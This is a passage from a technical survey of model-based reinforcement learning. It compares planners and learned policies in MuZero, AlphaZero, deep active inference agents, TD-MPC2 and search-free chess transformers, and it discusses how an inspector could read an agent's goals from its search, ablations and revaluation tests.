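- The representation function turns past observations into a first hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
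- The prediction function returns a prior and a value for any hidden state: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

MuZero's search has the same structure as AlphaZero's, with hidden states in place of positions. The value it backs up also includes the predicted rewards along the path. In training, the model starts from a recorded moment and runs forward for five steps using the actions the agent took. The loss at each step compares the predicted reward with the observed one, the predicted value with the later return, and the prior with the visit shares from the search.

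The loss does not require the hidden states to match the true state of the environment or to contain enough information to reconstruct an image. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed it this way so that the model would not waste capacity on irrelevant detail. They want value equivalence, which means that a sequence of actions starting from the same real situation should yield the same total reward in the model as in the environment.

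A value-equivalent model can use one hidden state for both a red room and a blue room in a maze if the same actions always lead to the same rewards in each. The colour of the walls then cannot be read from that state. MuZero also has no decoder like DreamerV3's.

The freedom does not seem to harm planning, at least in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times the search time it had in training, and it still matched AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules.

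MuZero's model also differs from AlphaZero's in that the agent's goal shapes it. It is trained on rewards, returns and the agent's own search results, so its hidden states mix facts about the world with facts about what earned reward. These are hard to separate in practice, so the mixture doesn't necessarily make the agent's intentions easier to find. The model may also lack information that would matter for a different goal. If it ignores the colour of the walls, for example, MuZero could not use it to plan for a new reward that depends on that colour.

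### What a search tree records

For every move the search considers, MuZero stores the visit count, average value, prior, predicted reward and next hidden state. AlphaZero's tree holds similar statistics, but with real positions instead of hidden states. An inspector can use either tree to reconstruct the principal variation, the sequence found by following the most-visited move at each step. Silver and colleagues print AlphaZero's principal variations for twelve common chess openings.

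In AlphaZero, an inspector can play through the principal line on a board. In MuZero, the hidden states along the line are opaque, but the moves are still identifiable, so an inspector can try them in the real game. This can fail because a line may contain an illegal move or continue after checkmate. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root, and Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the network to learn not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games.

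The principal line also becomes less reliable with depth. If the most-visited move gets 60% of the visits at each step, a search of 800 simulations leaves about 62 visits after five moves and about five after ten. In a board game, the same network supplies the prior for both players, so the opponent's replies in the line are the moves AlphaZero would consider in the opponent's place. The agent also searches again after every move and may abandon the line, so experiments are needed to measure how well the line predicts its later actions.

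Each move's value in the tree is the average of all the evaluations below it, whereas traditional chess programs assume the best reply at every step. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out, while the traditional method passes the largest error up to the root. But an average changes slowly when the search finds a strong reply. If 99 simulations value a move at 0.6 and the next one finds a reply that loses the game, the average falls only to 0.58. The value becomes more accurate as the search sends more simulations to that reply, but someone who reads the tree just after the discovery could miss the danger.

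Visit counts come closest to showing what the agent will do, but an inspector also needs the rule that turns them into an action. During training on Atari, MuZero samples an action with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count and the temperature T falls from 1 to 0.25. If action A has 5 visits and action B has 7, MuZero picks B 58% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 79% at 0.25.

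Some newer designs give the network an even larger role. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) added an output to MuZero that proposes a run of several actions. The run continues as long as the product of the actions' probabilities stays above one half, so if each has a probability of 0.8, the run is three actions long. The search can treat the run as a single step, and the agent can carry out the whole run before it searches again. On 26 Atari games, a version with runs of up to three actions averaged 1,054% of the human score, compared with 923% for MuZero. The search goes deeper with the same number of simulations, but it may not evaluate the situations in the middle of a run, so an inspector can learn less about them from the tree.

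In any of these agents, the tree shows whether the search examined and rejected a move or never tried it. Both kinds of move may have a low recorded value, but an untried move's value is only the placeholder. To test whether the prior settled the choice, an inspector can rerun the search from the same position with equal priors for all moves, or with many more simulations. If the agent then picks a different move, the original choice depended on the prior, and the reasons for it lie in the policy network's training.

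## Deep active inference: the habit network and the planner

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed to explain how brains work. It holds that living things act to stay within a limited set of states that suit them, such as a healthy body temperature. Deep active inference agents implement the theory with neural networks. Like AlphaZero, some of them combine a tree search with a network that learns to imitate it. Unlike AlphaZero's designers, theirs specify the goal as a prediction.

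### Preferences and expected free energy

An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a world model written as probabilities. It predicts the next hidden state s from the current state and an action, and the observation o from the state. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, a review of deep learning methods in the field, give the quantity that the agent minimizes to learn this model:

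F = KL(q(s), p(s)) − E[log p(o|s)]

Here p(s) is the model's prediction of the state and q(s) is the agent's belief after the observation arrives. This variational free energy is low when the prediction needed little correction and the model explains the observation well. DreamerV3 trains its world model on much the same two terms.

The agent's goal is a second distribution, P(o), which gives high probability to the observations the agent should bring about. Designers can derive it from an ordinary reward r(o) by making P(o) proportional to exp(ψ r(o)), so that log P(o) equals ψ r(o) plus a constant. The factor ψ sets the strength of the preference.

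To choose what to do, the agent scores possible sequences of actions. Papers on active inference call such a sequence a policy, but Mazzaglia and colleagues also use the word "plan", which avoids confusion with a network that maps states to actions. The score of a plan π is its expected free energy G(π), the sum over future steps of

G = −E[log P(o)] − [H(s) − E H(s|o)] − [E H(o|s) − E H(o|s, θ)]

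H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and θ stands for the parameters of the agent's own model. All the terms are predictions for one future step under the plan. The first term is small when the agent expects observations it prefers. The first bracket is the information the observation would give about the hidden state, and the second is the information it would give about θ. The agent favours plans with a lower G, which lead to preferred observations or provide information. It picks a plan π with probability proportional to exp(−ζ G(π)), where a higher precision ζ makes the choice less random.

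Suppose an agent can eat a snack or pull an unfamiliar lever. The lever always lights a lamp of the same colour, either red or green, but the model's parameters make both colours equally likely. P(o) assigns 0.4 to the snack and 0.3 to each colour. Neither plan would tell the agent anything about the hidden state. The snack scores −log 0.4 = 0.92. The lever scores −log 0.3 = 1.20, minus log 2 = 0.69 for what the agent would learn about its parameters, for a total of 0.51. With ζ at 4, the agent pulls the lever 84% of the time. Once its model has learned the colour, the lever's score rises to 1.20 and the agent pulls it only 24% of the time, although P(o) has not changed.

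### Plans, habits and guided search

As in forward search, there are usually too many plans to score them all. Mazzaglia and colleagues distinguish three designs that deal with this.

| Design | How the agent picks an action | What it computes about the future when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit plans | Scores sampled sequences and starts the best one | G for each sequence it tried |
| Habit policy | Runs a policy network once | Nothing |
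| Search guided by habits | Runs a tree search in which a policy network suggests actions | G and visit counts for each branch it explored |

Planning over every action sequence should give the best choice, but in practice agents sample promising sequences, much as PlaNet does. Sophisticated inference, a refinement, also computes what the agent would believe after each step. In Murphy's example of the two planners, it corresponds to the planner that chooses its second move after seeing where the first one led, rather than fixing both in advance.

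A habit policy avoids search by learning a long-term estimate of G, using the recursion G(s, a) = G₁(s, a) + γ E[G(s′, a′)], where G₁ is the score of a single step and γ is a discount factor. An ordinary value network uses a recursion of the same form. Millidge built an agent of this type in 2020. A critic estimates G for each action, and a policy network learns to match the probabilities that those estimates imply. The agent learned to balance a pole on a cart. Mazzaglia and colleagues expect that habit policies can reach optimal behaviour when the sources of uncertainty in the environment stay constant, but will fall short in environments with many rare, unexpected events.

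### The agent of Fountas and colleagues

*Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) combines habits with search. Its agent has an encoder, a transition network, a decoder and a habit network, named for acting quickly and without deliberation. At each decision, the encoder turns the current image into a latent state of ten numbers. A tree search like AlphaZero's starts from that state, with the habit network as the prior. When the search reaches a new state, it simulates three more steps using actions from the habit network, and computes G where AlphaZero would use its value estimate. The search runs up to 300 simulations in one task and 100 in another, and the agent then samples an action in proportion to the visit counts.

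The agent estimates how much it could learn about its parameters by running its networks several times with randomly chosen units switched off. Each run represents a different guess at the right parameters, and the more the runs disagree, the more there is to learn.

The habit network learns to reproduce the action that the planner chose in a given state. Its loss is D = KL(Q, P), where Q is the habit network's distribution over actions and P is the planner's. As in AlphaZero, the network then guides the planner's later searches.

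The search ends early if the largest visit share exceeds 1/|A| by more than a threshold T, where |A| is the number of actions. This rule controls how much deliberation goes into each choice, but as printed it gives odd results at the settings that worked best. On a task with four actions, performance peaked at a threshold of about 0.8. Even if every visit went to one action, the difference would be only 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so the search would always run to its limit. On a task with three actions, the best settings were 16 simulations and a threshold of about 0.1, which ends the search once one action has more than 43% of the visits. Taken literally, the rule would stop the search after a single simulation, and Fountas and colleagues mention no minimum. An inspector should therefore log how many simulations ran before each action, since a very short search leaves most of the choice to the habit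 network.

In the four-action task, called object sorting, the agent moves a shape around an image and earns a reward that depends on the shape and where it crosses the bottom edge. Fountas and colleagues used this reward as the agent's preference, and compared agents using three versions of G with a baseline that only maximized reward. All collected similar rewards, but the active inference agents explored more and predicted rewards better. Early in training the agent mostly explored, and it began to seek reward once its model had become reliable.

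The second task uses Animal-AI, a three-dimensional environment where the agent should reach green objects and avoid red ones. The agent planned routes around obstacles and could keep going when Fountas and colleagues cut its visual input, though it performed worse the longer the input was missing. They generated its training data with a fixed rule of moving toward the greenest pixels. They do not explain whether the habit network learned from the rule's actions or the planner's. If it learned from the rule's, its habits did not come from planning.

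The habit network's clearest benefit was speed. Producing the learning and performance curves for object sorting took about four days per agent with the full search, and 10 hours with the habit network alone or with a one-step planner. Fountas and colleagues concede that the full version of G may have no advantage over its reward term alone for an agent that aims only to maximize reward.

### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

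The divergence D between habit and planner has a second use in this agent. It sets a precision ω, which divides the variance of the transition network's predictions:

ω = u / (1 + exp((D − b)/c)) + d

The constants u, b, c and d are fixed. Fountas and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, which contradicts their description of it, and later papers give the version used here. In the Animal-AI settings, ω is about 7 when habit and planner agree and about 5 when they differ strongly. Fountas and colleagues reason that a large D means no habit has formed yet, so the agent probably knows little about the situation and should be less confident in its predictions and put less effort into learning these transitions in detail.

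The mechanism encouraged separate numbers in the latent state to represent separate features, which makes the model easier to read. In object sorting, one of the ten numbers came to represent the object's shape and another the reward.

D can be a misleading measure of uncertainty, however. If a planner splits its visits equally between two equally good actions while the habit network gives one of them 99%, D is 0.64 and ω drops to 5.4, although nothing important is uncertain. In the two-corridor example, suppose the planner has learned the new payoffs and gives the right corridor 99% of its visits, while the habit network still gives the left corridor 99%. D is then 4.5 and ω falls to 5, so the agent would treat its transitions as poorly known just when its model had improved. A small D doesn't prove that the transitions are well known either, because the habit network guided the planner's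 search and both rely on the same latent state.

D also does not determine whether the habit network or the planner acts. The agent can compute D only after planning, so using D to choose between them would save no computation. Fountas and colleagues describe habits as a way to save computation in familiar situations, but they give no rule for when the agent hands control to the habit network. In their comparisons, the experimenters chose which one acted.

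### A critical re-examination

Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, call this agent the most ambitious and complete of its kind and confirm that it solves object sorting. But they struggled to replicate its training on Animal-AI and found inconsistencies in the mathematics. The derivation of G treats the parameters θ as uncertain quantities, while the training loss treats them as ordinary network weights. One step drops θ from two probabilities without proof that this is allowed. Champion and colleagues derived the same term without that assumption and got a simpler formula, which would need different code.

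Champion and colleagues then built their own agents for a version of object sorting, adding one component at a time. A critic learns to predict G for each action, and the agent acts on those predictions without searching. They tried five definitions of G and three ways of picking an action. Only the definition that consisted of reward alone solved the task, and only with two of the three ways of picking an action. A standard agent without a world model did better than any of them.

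The agent that minimized the main version of G almost always moved the shape down. In that version, the information term is the mismatch between the transition network's prediction and the encoder's belief. Because this term is added to G, the agent can lower G by repeating an action whose result it already predicts well, which is the opposite of curiosity. Moving down also earned zero on average, while failing to reach the bottom edge within 50 decisions lost a point. Adding even 1% of this term to an agent that had been maximizing reward sharply reduced its reward.

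Adding a policy network made the results worse. Fourteen of the fifteen complete agents broke down numerically, and the other, which maximized reward alone, did no better than random play.

These results are weaker evidence against Fountas and colleagues than they appear. The definition of G closest to theirs subtracts the predicted uncertainty about the state from the uncertainty that remains after the observation. With this definition, the training loss broke down when the agent mixed its best action with random ones. Champion and colleagues also print some rules that pick the action with the highest G, although the agent should minimize G. This is presumably a mistake in the text, since the reward-only agent learned the task. Their experiments show how sensitive these agents are to the exact form of the information term, but leave open whether a search would have made the failed versions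 work.

The agent that always went down had a transition network that was confident only about going down, because it had good data only on what the agent did. An inspector reading the network could have guessed the agent's behaviour from this. But the agent's preferences favoured one bottom corner or the other depending on the shape, so they would have led the inspector to expect something else.

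### Replacing the tree search

Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2024), in *Active Inference Meeting Energy-Efficient Control of Parallel and Identical Machines*, adapted the agent of Fountas and colleagues to a simulated factory workstation, where it decides how many of six machines to keep running. The effects of a decision appear slowly, so a search only a few steps ahead barely distinguishes the options. The researchers therefore trained the transition network to predict 90 steps at once, and replaced the tree search with a single look-ahead for each action, assuming the agent repeats that action throughout.

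Their habit network no longer imitates the planner. It learns from recorded rewards by deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action. The agent samples its action from a fixed mixture:

P(a) = w Q(a) + (1 − w) σ(−G)

Here σ turns the action scores into probabilities and w is the weight of the habit. If the habit network gives an action a probability of 0.99 and the look-ahead gives it 0.1, the agent takes it 14% of the time when w is 0.05 and about 55% of the time when w is 0.5. An inspector can compute exactly how much the habit network and the look-ahead each contributed. This is much harder in a tree search, where the prior also affects which values the search collects.

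With w at only 0.05, the agent reached high rewards. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues trace this mainly to the term for information about the hidden state. On average, the preference term and the term for information about parameters hardly differed between actions. The planner computed the designers' preference function, which weighed production against energy use, but it had little influence on the planner's choice of action. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues also report that the agent could lose control of the system if trained for too long.

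### Written preferences and unread preferences

In active inference, the agent's goal is a distribution that people can inspect separately from its beliefs about the world, but how readable that distribution is depends on how designers specify it. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe preferences over observations or internal states, preferences given as rewards, and preferences learned from experience or demonstrations. People can interpret a preference over latent states only as well as they can interpret those states, and Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent's internal states need not correspond to those of the environment.

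The larger problem is that the habit network's only input is the latent state. If someone reverses P(o), a planner will score its plans differently at the next decision, but the habit network will not change without further training, like the policy in the two-corridor example. When the habit network acts alone, P(o) describes only what the agent was trained to bring about.

A habit can also preserve choices that never came from the preferences. In the lever example, a habit network trained while the lamp's colour was unknown pulls the lever with probability 84%. Once the model has learned the colour, the planner's probability of pulling it falls to 24%, but the habit network's stays at 84% until the network is retrained. Someone watching would conclude that the agent likes the lamp, but its preferences in P(o) favour the snack.

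In the combined design, the preferences affect a choice to the extent that the search uses them, which varies between decisions with the stopping rule and the habit network's suggestions. Reading P(o) doesn't show how large that effect is. Measuring it requires changing the preferences and observing the action. Fountas and colleagues left to future work the question of what happens when the task's objective changes.

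## Switching off the search

An agent that contains both a planner and a policy can act with either one. Researchers can therefore run the same trained agent with and without its planner and see what changes. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to learn what it contributed. A similar test works on robots that can act with or without first predicting video.

### What to measure

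Both runs use the same network weights. In one, the planner picks each action. In the other, the agent acts directly on its policy's output. Three measurements compare them:

- The score difference is the gap in average total reward between the two runs.
- The agreement rate is the share of states in which the planner and the policy would pick the same action.
- The divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are. A common choice is the total variation, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no action in common.

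Once the two runs take different actions, they reach different states, so researchers have to record the states from one run and apply both components to each state to see which actions they select.

A policy and a planner can earn similar scores while choosing many different actions. Suppose an agent has to reach a spot in an open field, five steps east and five steps north. Its policy goes east first and its planner goes north first. Both routes take ten steps and earn the same reward, but along the policy's route the two choices differ at each of the first five steps, so the agreement rate is 50%. The choice of route would matter a good deal to someone standing in the field.

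A policy can agree with the planner on almost every move and still fail most of the time. Suppose a puzzle takes 100 moves, the planner always solves it, and any departure from the planner's moves makes it unsolvable. A policy with a 99% chance of matching the planner at each move solves the puzzle with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, prove a limit on how far a score difference and a divergence can come apart. If J is the expected discounted reward of a policy and no reward exceeds R_max, then

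max over states of TV(π, π′) ≥ (1 − γ)² / (2 R_max) × |J(π) − J(π′)|

With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted return above 100. A gap of 50, half that maximum, guarantees only that the total variation is at least 0.0025 in some state. The theorem sets no upper limit on the total variation for a given gap.

The agreement rate also has a weakness, because it compares only the most probable actions. If the planner gives two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the policy gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the planner and policy disagree, although the total variation is just 0.02. If the planner gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the policy gives 0.51 and 0.49, they agree, although the total variation is 0.48. How often the policy departs from the planner also depends on how the agent chooses actions from the probabilities. A policy that gives the planner's most probable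 action 0.9 will depart from it one time in ten if the agent samples, and never if the agent always takes the most probable action.

### MuZero without its search

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues ran the standard experiment on MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). MuZero's search produces the targets that train the policy, picks the actions that generate the training data, and picks the actions after training. The researchers trained versions of MuZero that used the search for only some of these purposes.

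The eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy version of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks: a double pendulum (Acrobot), a running cheetah and a standing humanoid. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

| Training targets | Actions during training | Actions in the test | Median score |
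|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| One-step look-ahead | Search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Full search | Search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full search | Search | Search | 100% |

In the median task, an agent that searched throughout training but acted on its policy alone at test time kept about nine tenths of the full score. Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training.

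Results varied widely around the median. The policy alone matched the full agent in Hero and reached 97% of its performance in Minipacman, but only 33% in Acrobot. In Go, its win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, was 40%, compared with 72% for the full agent. In Sokoban it reached 88% of the full agent's performance, but the share of unsolved puzzles rose fivefold, from 3% to 15%.

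In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues took fully trained agents and varied only the number of simulations per move. Removing the search lowered scores by 7.4 percentage points across seven tasks, not counting Go, one of the two tasks that needed search most. Searching more than in training did not help much. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the score with the usual 10 to 50. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model add up over long simulated futures.

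Another experiment replaced the learned model with the real simulator. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled with 625 simulations, although the simulator contains information the player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Across tasks, the median gain was only about 2 points.

On five of the tasks, Hamrick and colleagues also made MuZero's model more readable by training it to reconstruct what the agent observes, as Dreamer's model does. The agents learned faster and their models became somewhat more accurate, but the search contributed to their scores in much the same way as before.

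These numbers are all scores, so they don't measure how often the search changed a move. In Hero, the search could have picked a different action at every step without changing the total score.

The experiment on unfamiliar situations is harder to reconcile with the hope that planners adapt where policies can't. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, then made things worse. Search with the real simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze. Millidge's direct optimizer adapts because it works out each case afresh, whereas MuZero's planner relies at every step on amortized policy and value networks.

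### Removing the policy instead

Hamrick and colleagues showed how strong that reliance is by replacing MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, tries every action at one level before going deeper, and picks the action with the highest value. Scores collapsed no matter how much of this search the agent did, even when the real simulator replaced the learned model and the value network was the only learned component in use.

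Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of breadth-first search try each one once. An agent that chose its actions this way did much worse than one that followed its policy. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value network is less accurate for actions the policy rarely takes, because training seldom covered the states that follow them. A search that tries every action and takes the one with the highest estimated value will therefore tend to choose actions whose values are overestimated.

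The gap between the policy's choice and what planning with the agent's own model would choose depends on the planner. MuZero's tree search mostly improves on the policy, while a breadth-first search of the same model with the same value network may choose badly. Someone who writes their own planner to infer the agent's goals may instead measure the value network's mistakes.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined the limits of MuZero's learned model. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and the Atari game Breakout. Throughout training, the agents did substantially better when they searched than when they acted on their policy alone. In most of Hamrick's tasks, search had only a small effect. He, Moerland and colleagues suggest that Hamrick's policies may already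 have been close to optimal, leaving planning little to add.

The value network could have caused the gain, so they removed it and estimated the value of each new state by random play inside the model. They then searched with either the learned model or the true one, and with either the trained prior or a uniform prior.

With equal priors, search in the learned model partly worked in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the trained prior and enough simulations, it beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search in the true model did. It never beat the policy in Breakout.

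The model's accuracy depends on the experience it was trained on. From a given state, He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of actions, eight steps long in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks, and compared the model's predicted reward with the actual reward. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents developed later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Planning can hardly find a better policy if the model doesn't predict a higher reward for it.

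He and colleagues also measured divergence directly in Cart Pole. The total variation between the policy and the search's visit shares was lower when the trained prior guided the search than when all actions had equal priors. The trained prior also reduced the model's prediction error along the simulated paths by keeping the search to states that the model predicts well.

Because the policy's prior guides the search, a high agreement rate between policy and planner partly reflects the policy's own influence. In the earlier example with a lopsided prior, a short search never tried the other move, so it would agree with the policy perfectly. Repeating the search with equal priors removes that influence, but it also sends the search into regions where the model may be wrong. If the choice changes, the prior may have determined the original choice, or the model may have misjudged an unfamiliar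 action. Testing the disputed action in the real environment, where that is safe, can distinguish the two.

### Chess and Go in a single pass

Board games show the largest effects of switching off the search. Playing strength is measured in Elo ratings, where a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, or about 91% for a 400-point lead. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 and its raw network, playing without look-ahead, at 3,055.

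Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran the same kind of comparison in chess. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, in one tournament of 400 games per pair.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
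| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Without search, AlphaZero's policy has an expected score of about 2% against the full program, and Leela's has about 4% against its own. Leela's policy is more than 500 rating points stronger than AlphaZero's, yet it trails its full program by nearly as much as AlphaZero's policy does. A strong policy is therefore not evidence that search has become redundant.

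Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In their tournament, the network also remained about 400 points below its teacher.

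In overwhelmingly winning positions, several moves could share the network's top score. In one game against a person, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. It might not have continued with that line, because the network has no record of its earlier moves and could switch between winning strategies until it no longer had a winning position. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of the best five had more than a 99% chance of winning. A person might see a plan in such a network's play even though the network chose each move separately.

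Agreement was only loosely related to skill, as it was for the Hex networks of Anthony and colleagues. Ruoss and colleagues measured how often smaller networks picked Stockfish's best move, and how many chess puzzles they solved with every move correct. A network trained to copy Stockfish's moves agreed with it 56.7% of the time and solved 65.7% of the puzzles. One trained to estimate the value of positions agreed only slightly more often, 58.5% of the time, but solved 77.5% of the puzzles. When several moves were equally good, Ruoss and colleagues counted only one, picked arbitrarily, as correct, so some of the moves counted as disagreements were just as good.

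These figures compare the network with Stockfish, the planner it learned to approximate. Measuring the policy–planner gap in an agent such as MuZero requires comparing its policy with the agent's own planner.

Networks that play without search have improved since. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from Leela's developers, describes transformers adapted to the chessboard. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these are stronger than their own networks of similar size and need less computation. One of the adapted transformers found the only drawing move in a fortress, a position that the weaker side can defend indefinitely, and correctly judged the game a draw. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network trained with the newer Stockfish 17 as its teacher and intended to produce a move for any arrangement of the board.

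*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that its developers rate at grandmaster level when it plays with its policy alone. BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100, although a player well below grandmaster strength might do the same. Programs that search are still much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. These can't be compared directly with the 2895 of Ruoss's transformer, which was earned against people rather than engines.

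"Without search" in all these cases means without a search that the programmers wrote, since a network may still search internally.

### Planners that start from a policy

A search tree cannot list every action open to a robot or simulated body, because a joint can move by any amount. TD-MPC2, a method often used as a benchmark for such tasks, instead plans three steps ahead with a learned model, starting from what its policy proposes. At each decision it refines 512 three-action sequences over six rounds, which takes 9,216 model predictions. A value network estimates the reward beyond the third step.

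Its policy learns to choose actions to which the value network assigns high values, rather than imitating the planner as MuZero's does. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tests this policy acting alone on 24 tasks from three benchmarks. DeepMind Control contains simulated bodies, HumanoidBench a humanoid robot, and Meta-World a robot arm, scored by the share of successful attempts.

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 with its planner | TD-MPC2's policy alone | Share kept |
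|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 367 | 56% |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 224 | 29% |
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.38 | 57% |

In the two-corridor example, a person misjudged the agent by consulting its planner when its policy was choosing the actions. Someone who reads TD-MPC2's policy is likely to make the reverse mistake, because its planner chooses the actions.

Lin and colleagues trace the mismatch to how the agent learns. The planner collects all the data, but the value network has to estimate how well the policy would do. It must therefore rate actions that the policy prefers and the planner never tries, and nothing in the data corrects it when it rates them too highly. An agent that acted on its policy would reach the overrated situation, get less reward than predicted, and correct its estimate. The planner often finds a better option within its three steps and avoids that situation,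 so the error goes uncorrected. But when the planner has to rely on the value network for what lies beyond those steps, the error can make it choose a worse action.

The errors grew with the complexity of the body. The value network overestimated the policy's actual return by 15% on a task with four action dimensions and by 231% on a simulated dog with 36. On a humanoid with 61, it overestimated the return by 2,159% on a running task and by 746% on another. An inspector who read the network's estimate as the agent's expectation of success would be badly misled. Lin and colleagues argue that the mismatch reinforces itself, because value errors widen the gap between planner and policy, and a wider gap leaves more errors uncorrected.

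The remedy adds one term to the policy's training that rewards it for staying close to the actions the planner recorded. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It reduced the overestimation, more than doubled the average score on HumanoidBench's walking and running tasks, and slightly improved results on DeepMind Control. On two tasks, a policy that only imitated the planner performed almost as well.

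Another successor, BMPC, trains its policy to imitate its planner from the start, much as AlphaZero does. Spieler and Behnke compared the planner and the policy on six control tasks with camera images. The policy alone scored slightly higher on two tasks, the same on one and lower on three, by at most 12%. With three trained agents per task, these differences are mostly within the noise.

So the gap depends heavily on how the policy was trained, but imitation doesn't close it on every task. Spieler and Behnke also built their own planner, Dream-MPC, which takes five sequences from the policy and improves each with a single gradient step through the model. It needs 15 predictions per decision instead of 9,216. Added to BMPC, it raised the score on Reach, a humanoid task, from 2,117 for the policy alone to 4,348. On Button Press, where the policy alone always succeeded, adding the planner lowered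 the success rate to 67%. The spread of results is consistent with two agents always succeeding and one always failing. Without Dream-MPC's penalty for uncertain predictions, the success rate returned to 100%, so the penalty had probably steered the failing agent away from a button its policy could already press.

Spieler and Behnke removed the policy and started the planner from random sequences, giving it 512 candidates and five rounds of improvement to compensate. Its score on making a humanoid run still fell from 531 to 7. This matches what Hamrick and He found in MuZero. The plan such an agent logs is usually a small correction to what the policy proposed.

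Dream-MPC also works with Dreamer, which normally has no planner. Adding it raised the first Dreamer's average score on each of four control tasks, for example from 751 to 836 on the running cheetah. A cross-entropy search that starts from the same kind of policy did worse than plain Dreamer on three of the four. Spieler and Behnke report that their version also learned from less data. This suggests that the planner helped to collect the training experience, so the gains don't isolate what planning adds when the agent acts. They do show that planning can improve on the policy or do worse than it, depending on the planner.

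## Changing the goal or the route

Removing the planner shows how much search contributes while the agent's circumstances stay the same. A revaluation test, which psychologists devised for rats, leaves the agent intact and changes those circumstances. The examiner changes the value of an outcome or the route to it, then lets the world model learn about the change. If the agent acts differently before its policy trains further, the world model probably contributes to the choice. If it acts as before, like the policy in the two-corridor example, it is acting on what it learned earlier.

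### Rats, people and devalued food

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, while another kind arrived for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned food, and others after eating the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no food. Rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others.

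Withholding the food matters because, if the lever still delivered it, the rats could learn to press less by trial and error, from each unpleasant mouthful. Without the food, a rat can press less only by combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad.

In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) found that the effect depends on practice. After 100 rewarded presses, rats still pressed less for the devalued food, but after 500 they kept pressing. Psychologists call an action that persists in this way a habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* cautions that overtrained animals ignore the devaluation only in tests that withhold the food, and that insensitivity alone does not prove a habit, because the animal may instead have trouble retrieving what it knows or acting on it.

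In *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explained the effect of practice by proposing two systems that learn side by side. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, a later extension of their model, calls these a "tree" and a "cache". The tree builds a model of the task and searches it for the best sequence of steps. The cache stores how much reward to expect from each action in a situation, but not where the action leads. For each action, the brain follows whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of its value. The tree learns a lot from a few experiences, but its search adds error at every step. The cache's estimates start out very uncertain and improve with practice.

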